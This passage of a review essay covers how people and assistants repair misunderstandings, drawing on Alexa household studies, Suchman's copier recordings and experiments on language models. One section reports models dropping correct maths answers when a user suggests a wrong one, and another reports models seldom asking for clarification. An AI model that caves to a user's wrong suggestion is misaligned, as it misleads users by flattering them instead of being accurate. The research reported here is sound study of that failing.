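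Rewording was the most common repair, ahead of exact repetition and changes in volume or pronunciation. Only repetition changed detectably over time, falling from 4.5 to 2.3 uses per 100 requests between the first and second parts of the study, among both children and adults. Perhaps the families learned that repeating a request rarely helps, but Mavrina and colleagues had not yet checked whether repetition worked less often than the alternatives. The drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of four such tests. I would want a larger sample before basing a design on it.

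In the questionnaires, families who gave up more often were less satisfied with Alexa at the end of the study, but the number of successful repairs made no detectable difference to satisfaction. People may be no happier after a successful repair because of the work it took. The study also found that people reworded requests more when they did not blame their own speech for the failure, but that analysis fitted five explanatory factors to nine families, too few for a firm conclusion.

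### Repair as a family activity

In the quiz, Emma asks for the game, all four Kents make requests to the Echo, and Susan's complaint keeps Carl trying. When two people talk, whoever said the thing that caused the trouble usually fixes it. Here, anyone at the table can try to fix a failed request, and each person can hear which versions have already failed.

Sharing also has drawbacks, because the Echo takes instructions from anyone and the Kents have to settle among themselves whose turn it is. While Susan is busy with her phone, Emma says "Alexa". "No, hold on a minute," says her mother. Emma carries on, raises her voice when Susan tries to talk over her, and gets the music she wanted. An assistant that treats each new request as evidence about the last one would have to work out that Emma was competing with Susan's request, not trying to fix it.

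Parents often supply what a child's request lacks. In one of the German homes, a boy asked Alexa what he could do with his mum and sister. Alexa transcribed him correctly but did not respond. A woman, presumably his mother, turned his question into search terms, asking for "events in" their city "today". That failed, and when she asked what was happening there today, Alexa defined the word "today". She then left out "today", asked for events in the city, and got a program that recommends them.

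Two children in another home had no such help when they asked for the most agile animal in the world. Alexa heard the German word for "most agile" as "most venomous", then as "longest", and then as "most beloved". Twice it got the word right but described the wrong animal. The children took turns, repeated the question more loudly and varied it slightly. After eight requests, Alexa told them that it liked seahorses, and they stopped asking.

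Mavrina and colleagues could see family help only when the helper spoke to Alexa, because Amazon's log leaves out advice given across the room. For that kind of help, they cite Beneteau and colleagues (2019), who found relatives giving each other instructions or steering the exchange back to its subject. The older adults and caregivers studied by Mathur and colleagues turned to other sources of information around them when the medication system failed to help, much as Susan used her phone.

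### Young children and a game that could not hear them

The clearest evidence on small children comes from an accident. In *Why Doesn't It Work?*, Cheng, Yen and colleagues gave 14 children aged 3 to 5 a tablet with a Sesame Street game for two weeks, after all of them had played a working version in the laboratory. In one part of the game, a duck walks on screen and the child has to say "quack". The researchers' recording software took over the microphone, so the game could not pick up anyone's voice while a recording was running, whatever they tried. This left 107 recordings of children trying to fix the exchange.

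Children repeated the word "quack" in 79% of the recordings, changed their volume in 63%, and varied the word or its pronunciation in 34%. Many paused after each attempt, sometimes for as long as ten seconds, as though waiting for the duck to respond. When the game prompted "Say quack out loud!", one child shouted "QUACK OUT LOUD!" Another tried "Queek!" The game gave a spoken prompt 91 times, and children ignored it only twice, even after many failures.

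The children rarely asked for help (in 6 recordings) and gave up in only 18. Cheng and colleagues heard signs of frustration in 23% of recordings. This persistence may not carry over to other tasks, because the duck's part of the game lasted at most 35 seconds and moved on by itself, so children could tell it would end soon. These children mostly repeated themselves, while the German families mostly reworded what they had said, because the game had told the children exactly what to say.

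Parents were present or involved in just over half the recordings. Their responses fell into four stages:

1. Suggesting: they told the child to try again or hold the tablet up.
2. Intervening: they quacked at it themselves.
3. Resigning: they said they didn't know what was wrong, and often reassured the child ("That's a good quack!").
4. Pronouncing: they declared the duck broken.

Parents moved back and forth between these stages, but they generally went from blaming the child to blaming the game. Only adults suggested a technical cause such as the microphone, and they were right. A child alone with the tablet could not have worked this out, and the duck held a wing to its ear and asked for another quack, which suggested that the child's quack was the problem.

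### What first-time users learn

If people learn from failed requests, their failure rate should fall. *First users’ interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, by Barthel, Helmer and Reineke, provides the best evidence that it does. The researchers followed six German-speaking households for seven to ten weeks from the day they installed an Echo Dot. Amazon's logs contained 5,502 commands from the 16 users. The researchers also used their own version of the Nottingham recorder, which kept the 90 seconds before and the 90 seconds after the wake word.

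The researchers had fully transcribed the longer recordings from only one household, which had two people. About half of that household's commands failed at the start of the seven weeks, and about a quarter failed by the end. The form of a command made a large difference to whether it failed.

| Form | Example (translated) | Share of commands | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase without a verb | "Alexa, louder" | 42.7% | 29.6% |
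| Instruction | "Alexa, play my audiobook" | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| Question | "Alexa, how is the weather today" | 22.4% | 40.7% |
| Statement | "Alexa, ah that's too difficult" | 3.2% | 90.9% |

Over the seven weeks, users stopped phrasing requests as statements, and their questions worked more often as they dropped the types that failed. In one recording, for example, a mother tells Alexa that they'd like to play a game for five-year-olds, and it says it doesn't know. She asks twice whether they can play a game with it, and Alexa explains how to play music. Then her child asks "what can we play", and Alexa offers a list of games. About ten minutes later, the mother wants a game again. Her first question fails, but then she asks "what games are there", which works. She seems to have learned the useful form from her child.

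The failure rate may also have fallen because people stopped asking for things that didn't work, a possibility Barthel and colleagues also raise. Across all six households, use fell by about 4% with each day on which people used the device, from an estimated 31 commands on the first. A household that ends up asking mainly for timers and music will have fewer failures even if nobody has become better at repair. The error rate in the Baltimore homes stayed level for four weeks, which is a further reason not to generalise from one household.

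Logs can make repairs hard to see. In the same household, 155 of the 468 commands were missing from Amazon's log, mostly instructions to stop or to change the volume. Failures also came in clusters, with 67 of the 149 failed commands directly following another failure and 26 coming after a single success. That success was often "Alexa, stop", said to cut off something the user hadn't wanted. This command is one of the clearest signs that the previous answer was wrong, but a table of outcomes counts it as a success, and it may be missing from Amazon's log.

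### Laughter

Research described in the University of Gothenburg's *Laughter reveals how we use AI at home* suggests that laughter, though common in these recordings, is a poor sign of errors. Erik Lagerstedt, Christine Howes and colleagues analysed audio from families who had recently started using Alexa. People laughed when it misunderstood a command, but also when it said something unexpected or seemed prudish. They laughed with each other and almost never with the device, to share a joke, manage irritation or show that they had understood one another. In the one case where a person was using Alexa alone, the laugh was mainly meant to attract someone in the next room.

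The team tried to sort the laughs into categories from earlier work, such as reactions to technical errors or to jokes, and found that one laugh often fit several. In the Kents' quiz, for example, Emma and Carl laugh at Liam's "please" before Alexa has answered him. The laugh is related to trouble, since Liam is making fun of two failed attempts, but software that matched laughs to the nearest response would link it to the wrong one.

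Words addressed to the device can mislead in the same way. At a New Year's party in one of the Nottingham households, Isabel asks for some New Year's music and gets instrumental jazz. "Alexa, this is not what we wanted," she says, laughing. Her complaint is correct, but it is also a joke for the guests. Nikos, the host, tells Alexa to shut up, and Isabel tells it that Nikos apologises for being so rude. Alexa says "hi there" while the jazz keeps playing. Reeves and colleagues read the apology as a comment on Nikos's manners rather than an apology to a machine. The jazz ends only when Nikos says "stop".

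### Whether this counts as conversation

Porcheron and colleagues conclude that "conversational interface" is the wrong name for such a device. The Kents use the Echo during a conversation with each other, but the researchers do not consider the exchange with the Echo itself a conversation. They argue that when people take paired turns, such as question and answer, what the first turn counts as is not settled until someone responds. If Susan had told Carl to set them a quiz and he had replied "are you asking me or telling me?", he would have been questioning what she meant, and she could have answered him. When Alexa treated her instruction as a question, it gave a response that a designer had fixed beforehand, and the family treated it as faulty output to work around. The researchers therefore advise designers to think in terms of requests and responses, and to judge each response by what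 the user can do next.

Their argument also depends on how people treat the device, and the laughter study supports them on this point. If people laugh at Alexa and with each other, they are not treating it as one of the group.

The paper dates from 2018 and describes voice interfaces as "presently" following only a predetermined structure, which is much less true now. Habscheid, Hector and colleagues observe in *Voice Assistants in Private Homes* that ChatGPT has made the earlier assistants look unwieldy. A language model generates each reply to fit the current turn and the ones before it. Its reply to Susan can be a question about whether she wants a quiz or wants to know about one, and if she says "no, the other one", its next reply can treat her earlier request differently. This is the strongest reply to Porcheron and colleagues because it accepts their own test. If later turns can change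 what earlier turns count as, the exchange has the property they found missing, whatever is going on inside the machine.

I think this reply refutes the argument from fixed structure but not the one about how people treat the device. The card players in Brittany who whispered around ChatGPT, and the listener who gave up saying "oui" to it, were using a model that could handle their words, but the software around it still could not detect who was speaking to whom or whether a turn had finished. Recordings of families living with such assistants for months would show whether people come to treat them as participants in the conversation. The Brittany recordings cover only single occasions, and the Baltimore households hardly used ChatGPT.

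The choice of name affects how people try to repair misunderstandings. People who believe they are in a conversation will expect "No, I meant the other one" to work, and with the older Alexa it often didn't. But assistants with better language skills still need to respond in the way Porcheron and colleagues recommend. Emma could reject "b b intro" because the device had said it aloud. If a fluent assistant had chosen the wrong game without saying so, she would have had nothing to reject until the music started.

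## What assistants do when they have misunderstood

When an assistant may have misunderstood a request, it can say that it did not understand, ask a question, offer a guess for the user to confirm, act on its guess and say what it is doing, or correct itself once the user reacts. Each response requires something different from the user and reveals different misunderstandings.

| Move | Example | Cost to the user | What it can expose |
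|---|---|---|---|
| Say it did not understand | "I'm having trouble understanding" | Another attempt, often with little idea what to change | Only a failure that the assistant has detected |
| Ask a question | "Who would you like to call?" | One more turn, even if the assistant would have guessed right | A gap that the assistant has detected in the request |
| Offer a guess | "You want to hear a station for b b intro, right?" | A yes or no every time | A mishearing or a wrong choice, before any harm is done |
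| Act and say so | The assistant names a radio station as it starts to play | Nothing if it is right, stopping or undoing the action if it is wrong | Any mistake that shows in the words, once the action has begun |
| Correct itself after a reaction | "You don't seem pleased, did I get that wrong?" | An explanation if it was wrong, reassurance if it was right | Only a mistake that the user has noticed and reacted to |

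An assistant can apologise only for a problem it has detected. *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (Cuadra, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites Dan Bohus's distinction between non-understandings, where the system gets nothing useful from the user's words, and misunderstandings, where it interprets them incorrectly. An assistant that has heard "Denice" as "Venice" has no reason to apologise, and the user can catch the mistake only if the reply includes "Venice".

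When an assistant says what it is doing and has understood correctly, the user has almost nothing extra to do. *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design* (Fischer, Reeves and colleagues, 2019) describes a man called Rob who asks Alexa for the radio station All FM. Alexa names the station as it starts to play, and Rob says nothing more. The paper also cites a study of a Japanese sushi restaurant where staff repeat each ingredient a customer orders, so that the customer can correct mistakes. This works less well for actions that are hard to undo. Someone who meant to text Denice Johnson isn't helped by hearing that the text has gone to Denice Cassaro, so it is worth an extra turn for the assistant to offer its guess before sending.

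Even a vague admission of trouble can help if it points to the right kind of problem. Rob once drew out the word "start" when he asked for white noise, and Alexa replied that it was having trouble understanding. He asked again with a shorter "start" and the request worked, though repeating it unchanged might also have worked.

Commercial assistants have not always responded to misunderstandings in the ways people prefer. Galbraith (2024), in *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*, gave Siri and Google Assistant 60 spoken requests in English and Spanish, most with the nonsense word "tatata" in place of the key detail. The assistants most often treated the nonsense as a real name (14 times) or searched the web (11 times). They asked for the missing detail only 7 times. Galbraith then showed 100 people written examples of ten kinds of response. They found a request for clarification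 most acceptable, followed by an admission of misunderstanding, and a web search least acceptable. These readers were not waiting for a result, so they may have been more patient with questions than real users are.

An assistant's question can also create a new problem. When an assistant asked something like "For what time?", Galbraith answered "Huh?", which would normally get a person to repeat or reword the question. Google Assistant abandoned the request in 36 of 40 cases. Siri abandoned it in only 2 and asked for the information again in 17.

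### An assistant that corrects itself

Cuadra and colleagues tested self-correction on 101 university students in a laboratory. The students imagined that they were about to drive to a friend's house and that Alexa could see their reactions through a camera. They read four requests from a screen: for directions to Denice Johnson's house, a text to her, a reminder and some relaxing music. Alexa could not detect their reactions. The researchers had scripted its replies, and each student got one of four versions.

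| Version | Students | What Alexa did when they asked for relaxing music |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no correction | 22 | Played relaxing music |
| Mistake, no correction | 30 | Played heavy metal and did not understand "stop" |
| Mistake, then correction | 19 | Played heavy metal, asked if it had got that wrong, and changed the music after the student's answer |
| No mistake, needless correction | 30 | Started relaxing music, broke off to ask if it had got that wrong, and resumed after the student's answer |

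Afterwards, the students rated how successful, efficient and frustrated they had felt. Those whose Alexa corrected its mistakes scored 2.3 standard deviations higher than those whose Alexa did not, a very large difference. Students whose Alexa made no mistakes scored higher still, 1.4 standard deviations above those whose Alexa corrected its mistakes. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because earlier studies had found that people liked robots that made errors.

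When Alexa "corrected" something that was right, students felt about 0.9 standard deviations less successful than with the faultless version, but not detectably less successful than students whose Alexa had corrected real mistakes. They rated Alexa as more anxious than any other group did, and one called its checks "slightly annoying". Needless checking can also convince people that a correct action was wrong. Eight of the 30 students in this group later reported that Alexa had made mistakes and repaired them, although it had made none.

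The benefit of correction looks large partly because the Alexa that didn't correct itself performed so badly. When a student objected, "I said Denice Johnson's house", it replied that it didn't get that. It completed none of the four tasks, while the self-correcting Alexa completed all four. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that doesn't look for its own mistakes but accepts the user's corrections. The self-correction was also limited, because Alexa only asked what it had done wrong and the student had to supply the correction.

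These effect sizes still allow a rough estimate of when checking is worthwhile. If an uncorrected error lowers satisfaction by 2.3 units and a needless check lowers it by 0.9, checking helps on balance when the chance of an error is above about 28% (0.9 divided by 3.2). About a quarter of exchanges in the Baltimore homes went wrong, so an Alexa that checked after every request would do slightly more harm than good. It would need some sign of an error before checking, but the Baltimore participants reacted aloud to only 14% of errors. A camera might detect more reactions, though some of the students found that idea creepy.

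### Challenging a language model's answer

Users often ask a language model whether it is sure of an answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how models respond to this, using 5,111 short maths problems, 2,511 of them solvable and 2,600 not. In one unsolvable problem, Faye puts her pencils and crayons into 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and the question is how many crayons she has. A person would probably question the minus sign, but Claude answered −96.

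The researchers gave every problem to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral 7B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They then challenged each answer, right or wrong, in three separate ways:

1. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without saying what the problem is.
2. "Are you sure that ... is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in, shows which part is in doubt.
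3. "Shouldn't it be 36?" proposes a replacement. The researchers chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems.

This produced 76,665 replies. A reply to an unsolvable problem counted as right if it declined to give a number, for example by saying the question had no answer. The ranges in the table cover the different challenges.

| Model | Solvable problems: right at first | Right answers kept when challenged | Unsolvable problems: right at first | Wrong answers put right when challenged |
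|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | over 99% | 41% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–99.7% | 45% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 42% | 34–46%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | 40% | about 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (derived) | 95% | 57–69% | 18% | 45–52% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their earlier answers. On solvable problems, GPT-4o repeated 72–73% of its wrong answers and Phi-4 repeated 75–82%. On unsolvable problems, Phi-4 repeated up to 92% of its wrong answers. If one of these models repeats its answer when a user challenges it, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

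The DeepSeek model had the opposite fault. It corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems but abandoned 31–43% of its right ones. Because it had initially got 95% right, challenging it on 1,000 solvable problems would lose roughly 300 to 400 right answers and gain only 30 to 35. Mistral's behaviour depended on the wording of the challenge. It kept 92% of its right answers when the challenge repeated the answer, but only about 63% after a bare "Are you sure?" or the suggestion of 36.

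Both models became much less accurate on solvable problems after the challenges, but the exact losses are uncertain. An appendix gives their accuracy after the challenges as 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral, while the figures in the table imply more than 60% for both.

Suggesting 36 as the answer had its greatest effect on unsolvable problems. Claude gave that answer to them 1,127 times, more than any other model, while GPT-4o was hardly more likely to give it than after the other challenges. The paper's title calls Claude a second-guesser, but that description fits its behavior only on the unsolvable problems. On solvable ones, Claude kept 98% of its right answers and corrected 12–24% of its wrong ones.

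Many wrong answers to unsolvable problems came with some warning. Lachenmaier and colleagues estimate that Claude mentioned the difficulty in 70% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o in 60% and Phi-4 in 42%. The estimates come from a simple classifier that was right only 75% of the time, so the differences between models are less certain than they look. A user who reads only the final number will miss these warnings.

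Challenging a sum also differs from correcting someone who has misunderstood you. Annie knew what she meant when she told Zebrach that she meant the roads, so he had every reason to accept the correction, but someone who asks "Shouldn't it be 36?" may be wrong about the arithmetic. A good assistant should accept a correction about what the user wants but recheck a disputed fact. GPT-4o's firmness about sums therefore doesn't show that it would ignore a user who says they wanted the code in a different programming language. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balaraman and colleagues in which GPT models often failed to take in such corrections, but that study is older still, and all five models in the maths experiment now have successors.

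### How rarely language models ask

On the unsolvable problems, the models gave a number more often than they questioned the problem. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in logs of real use from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Using GPT-4o-mini to label each turn, they found that the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs.

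Users and assistants have different jobs, so these figures don't show that models ask for clarification a third as often as people. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which people played the assistant, and these human assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. The users' behaviour differed more clearly. They corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 7% of their turns with a person, but in about 23% with a language model. The tasks differed between the collections, so not all of this gap is due to the assistants, but it suggests that the models asked too rarely for the number of problems that arose.

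The models often covered several possibilities at once instead of asking what the user meant. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. This saves a turn, but the user has to find the relevant part. Trouble also tended to continue once it had started. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening turns were corrections or rewordings, and when the opening turn was one, the chance that the user's next turn was too rose to 30%.

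Shaikh and colleagues built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat, such as "I need to remove a heart". A model scores by asking a question where the original user later had to correct, clarify or follow up, and by simply answering where the user did not. Models from 2024 and early 2025 answered in 96% of the cases that needed only an answer, but asked a question in about 2% of the cases that called for one. The test may be too strict, since a later correction doesn't prove that a question at the start would have prevented it.

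Failure to notice ambiguity explains only part of this reluctance to ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer without a date. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition rates somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous.

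More recent models often recognise that they need more information but stop asking too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on puzzles with up to four missing facts. In one example, a hidden animal can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin also takes questions about eggs and feathers. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, the models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number barely helped them choose what to ask. They could solve the logic puzzles when they had all the facts, so the difficulty was in getting the missing ones.

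Some systems state an assumption instead of asking for clarification. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that research a question and write up an answer, including GPT-5.4 with tools. When they recognised that a query was vague, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. The user can reject the assumption, but only after the agent has finished the work. In three of four conditions, vagueness reduced the quality of answers more when the agents showed they had noticed it than when they did not. This may be because the agents mainly noticed the vaguest queries.

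Training can make a model ask questions much more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a system that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. The system also judged correctly whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases. The second figure matters because a system could score high on the first by asking about everything. Other methods that asked at a similar rate could be much worse at judging when to ask.

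### Checking or getting on with the task

A question from the assistant delays the result, and Fischer and colleagues argue that progressivity, or keeping things moving, is a basic concern in conversation. They draw on work by Stivers and Robinson, who found that if the person asked doesn't answer, someone else may answer instead, because people care more about getting an answer than about who gives it. Fischer and colleagues see a similar concern in how the Nottingham households dealt with failed requests. They advise designers to consider whether a shorter reply would get the user to the next step sooner, but they recognise that a reply that checks the assistant's understanding shows the user whether things are going in the right direction.

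Fischer and colleagues analysed a few exchanges closely and did not measure preferences, so their evidence doesn't show that people dislike questions. A question can help people get on with a task if it gives them something definite to accept or reject, as "b b intro, right?" did for Emma.

Asking users questions may have a less obvious drawback, which *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before giving an answer that fitted their replies. The researchers had prepared all the answers, and two of the three that each person received broke one of the task's stated requirements.

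People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant, but they spent less time reading each answer (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds in the group without questions). They accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%). Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because the answers matched preferences they had just given. But they also trusted the answers more on requirements that the questions had not covered.

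People found mistakes hardest to catch when the assistant had asked a question about the same part of the task. For example, the assistant asks whether someone wants to install the lock themselves, and they say yes. It then recommends a lock that they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive, although the task allows only one. Participants accepted 60% of answers with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned a part of the task that the assistant had not asked about. When they could request changes, they also described this kind of mistake less often (23% compared with 37%). Asking about installation told the assistant what the person wanted but made people less likely to notice the late delivery.

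Asking more often is therefore most justified when a wrong guess is likely and hard to undo. When an assistant plays a radio station, it only needs to name the station as it starts, because the listener can stop it at once. Before sending a message or buying something, it should state what it is about to do and wait for a yes. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that it should repeat the fixed requirements, such as the delivery deadline, as well as the preferences it has asked about. The researchers did not test whether this would make people check more carefully.

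## How a misunderstanding passes without anyone noticing

A reply reveals a misunderstanding only if it differs from the reply the user would have got if they had been understood. Often the two are the same. The clearest account of what happens then is in Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, which analysed films of people using a photocopier's built-in "expert help system" for the first time. Users specified what they wanted to copy, and the system displayed instructions on a screen. It could not see or hear them and detected only changes in the machine, such as a raised lid or paper in the feeder. After each change, the system worked backwards from the finished job to find the first step not yet done, and displayed the instructions for that step.

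*Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 research report published as a book in 1987, also explains the method. Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs so that the recording would capture what they thought was going on, since partners have to tell each other. She then laid out each episode in columns that separated everything the users said and did from the small part the machine could detect.

### The garden path

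In one recording, two people want four copies of a three-page document. Earlier copiers took pages one at a time, but this one needs all three in the document handler at once. The display has an instruction about this, but nothing suggests that the pair read it. The table uses Suchman's columns.

| What the users were doing | What the sensors registered | What the machine did next | What this meant in the program |
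|---|---|---|---|
| Loading page one of three | A document in the handler | Displayed an instruction to press Start | All the originals are loaded |
| Making four copies of page one | Someone pressed Start | Delivered four copies | Copy the document four times |
| Asking "So it made four of the first?" | Nothing | Displayed a message about finished copies | The job is complete |
| Swapping page one for page two, ready for another round | The handler empty, then full again | Displayed an instruction to remove the original | The original is still in the handler |

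Anyone who knew the machine would have heard the mistake in "So it made four of the first?" The user looks at the display for an answer, but the message there is true whether the job was to copy page one or the whole document, and she says "Okay." Suchman calls this a garden path. The user makes a mistake that the sensors can't distinguish from a correct action, so the machine carries on as normal and seems to confirm what she did.

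The instruction to remove the original could have alerted the user, but she takes it as describing what she has just done. "I've moved the original," she says, "and put in the second copy." She and the machine are now each waiting for the other. The mistake happened several steps earlier, and nothing on the display indicates it.

A new instruction can reassure people even when they have noticed that something doesn't fit. Another pair had to slide a cover to the left but closed the whole unit that contained it. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so it again displayed the instructions for opening the unit, which the pair took for the next step. "You must have done that," one said. The other replied that she had just banged it down and hadn't slid anything firmly to the left. She laughed, and they went on.

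Third-position repair can't help here, because every reply from the copier was compatible with both versions of the job.

### The false alarm

A third pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The machine first had to make a single loose master copy, so it delivered one sheet and displayed the next instruction. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one user said. After a long pause, the other asked what they should do. Nothing had gone wrong, but the users had expected the finished copies at this point.

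Suchman calls this a false alarm. Abbaschian describes it as a system finding trouble where there is none, but in Suchman's recordings the user does this. The machine could not detect the users' confusion, just as it could not detect the mistake in the garden path. False alarms can also cause real errors. Later on the same tape, the pair waited eleven seconds for the other four copies, then concluded that they would have to do the whole procedure five times. Neither a user's complaint nor a user's silence proves whether the machine has worked correctly.

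### An alarm at seven

The wording of a reply can also create or prevent a garden path. Suppose a woman with an early train to catch asks at ten in the evening for an alarm "at seven". The assistant has set several evening alarms for her that week, so it sets this one for seven the next evening instead of seven in the morning.

| Possible reply | Would it be the same if the assistant had chosen the morning? | What she could catch |
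|---|---|---|
| "Okay." | Yes | Nothing |
| "Alarm set for seven." | Yes | A mishearing, such as "eleven" |
| "Alarm set for seven tomorrow." | Yes | A wrong hour or a wrong day |
| "Alarm set for seven p.m." | No | The wrong half of the day |
| "Alarm set for 21 hours from now." | No, it would be nine hours | Any wrong time, if she does the sum |
| "Seven in the morning or the evening?" | The assistant has not chosen yet | The ambiguity, before it sets anything |

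"Alarm set for seven" fits what she expects, and so does the longer reply that includes "tomorrow". Extra detail helps her notice a misunderstanding only if it would have been different under the other reading. This is why "four copies of a one-page document" could have exposed the mistake at the copier. Suchman accepts that a designer could program a check for single pages, but she expects other versions of the problem to be harder to test for.

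Abbaschian points out that the size of a misunderstanding is separate from the chance of discovering it. The woman would have objected at once if the assistant had started playing a song called "Seven", but an alarm set twelve hours off can sound normal.

Explicit replies carry a small risk that the user will think the assistant made a mistake when it didn't. If the assistant had correctly set the alarm for the morning and said "nine hours from now", a sleepy user could have miscounted and cancelled it.

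### When nobody notices

People can miss much stranger replies than "Alarm set for seven". Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, had pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes. Each student in a pair saw a differently coloured version of the same cartoon of five famous people, and together they had to find the differences. Without their knowing, a second pair did the same with a cartoon of five other people. Four times during the chat, the software connected each student to someone from the other pair for 30 seconds, with nothing on the screen to mark the change.

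Afterwards, the researchers explained that some chats had been crossed in this way and offered students $3 for correctly saying whether theirs was one of them. They discarded the answers of one student who said yes but had reported no trouble. Of the other 19, 8 (42%) said their chat had not been crossed. Twenty new students then discussed which of the famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with. The researchers kept the answers of 15 of them, and 5 of those 15 (33%) missed the crossings.

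The crossings weren't subtle. Most students received at least one message about a person or object that was not in their cartoon and had not come up before. When the researchers described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all of them expected people to notice. Four judges who knew about the crossings and looked for them in the transcripts misclassified only 1 of 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 4 of 20 from the second.

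Fewer people may have noticed than these figures suggest. Galantucci and Roberts also had 20 students chat without any crossings, and 6 of them (30%) said their chats had been crossed. In the crossed chats, counting the discarded answers, 26 of 40 (65%) said so. If people who notice nothing still answer "crossed" 30% of the time, only about half of the 40 noticed.

But the researchers asked students what caused the oddness, not just whether they noticed any. A student who noticed a strange message but blamed a confused partner could answer "not crossed" and be counted as having missed it. The samples are also small, so the exact shares are uncertain.

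People are good at finding such explanations. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random. The students took the answers as advice, and when one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. A user who assumes that an assistant's odd reply must be relevant could invent a reason for it in the same way.

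Unnoticed misunderstandings are hard to show in ordinary conversation because doing so requires evidence of what each person had in mind. Abbaschian cites a 2026 study in which Li and colleagues used recordings of pairs working from maps that did not fully match. For roughly 13,000 expressions, they compared what the speaker meant with what the listener understood. Some pairs seemed to agree on a landmark while thinking of different ones, particularly where their maps showed different numbers of the same landmark. Abbaschian treats the findings as suggestive because the study used a language model to label the expressions.

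### When someone notices and lets it pass

*Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* (Jefferson, 2007) describes listeners who knew enough to correct a mistake but didn't. In one phone call, Claire mentions that Sara has a class on "Tuesdays and Wednesdays and Friday", and Sara says "Mm hm". Claire then corrects Friday to Thursday, and Sara says "Mm hm" again. Sara presumably knows the days of her own class, so by responding the same way to both versions, she may be treating the difference as too small to matter.

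Jefferson thinks that people caught letting a mistake pass usually say "I knew what you meant". She finds the excuse plausible but absurd, since people also have to know what a speaker meant in order to correct them. Still, it explains why letting a mistake pass often does little harm between people. Sara knows when her class is even if Claire names the wrong day. With an assistant, the mistake can be in the action itself, so a user who hears "seven p.m." and doesn't correct it still has an alarm set for the evening.

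People may also let something pass when they haven't understood it. Firth (1996), in *The discursive accomplishment of normality*, studied managers who did business with each other in English, which was nobody's first language. They worked to make their talk seem orderly and normal even when their English was very unusual. A listener can do this by letting an unclear word pass, hoping that its meaning will become clear or stop mattering. This lets them carry on with their business, but to an observer it looks like understanding.

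One reason people don't correct a misunderstanding is that a correction can embarrass someone. In an experiment with the chatbot Cleverbot, Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that participants made the most effort to reach an understanding when a person spoke the chatbot's words aloud and participants believed the words were that person's own. This is the opposite of what the risk of embarrassment might lead us to expect, which is that people would challenge a machine more freely.

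The same chatbot produced the words in every condition, so the difference probably comes from how people responded to trouble rather than how much trouble there was. People who expect little sense from a program may let nonsense pass that they would question if a person said it. These participants were only making conversation, and with a much weaker system than today's, so the effect could be smaller now for someone who needs an assistant to get a job done.

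### When the consequence reveals it

Jefferson once told someone that an acquaintance reminded her of Prince Andrew. When the subject came up again days later, she learned that there was a striking resemblance, but to Prince Charles. "Why didn't you tell me?" she asked. The listener had let the mistake pass. So a speaker and a listener can notice the same error at very different times.

Suchman cites the linguist John Gumperz, who remarked that people often leave a conversation thinking it went very well and find out later that they disagree about what was said. Evidence of such late discoveries consists mostly of anecdotes and general observations like his. Researchers rarely record both the conversation and the later discovery. One exception involving an assistant is the case of the caregiver whose change to a medication reminder turned out to have lasted only one day.

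Delay also makes the cause harder to find. The woman with the early train wakes up late and may think that she slept through her alarm or turned the volume down. She has no good evidence of what went wrong until the alarm rings at seven that evening.

### People who cannot check the answer

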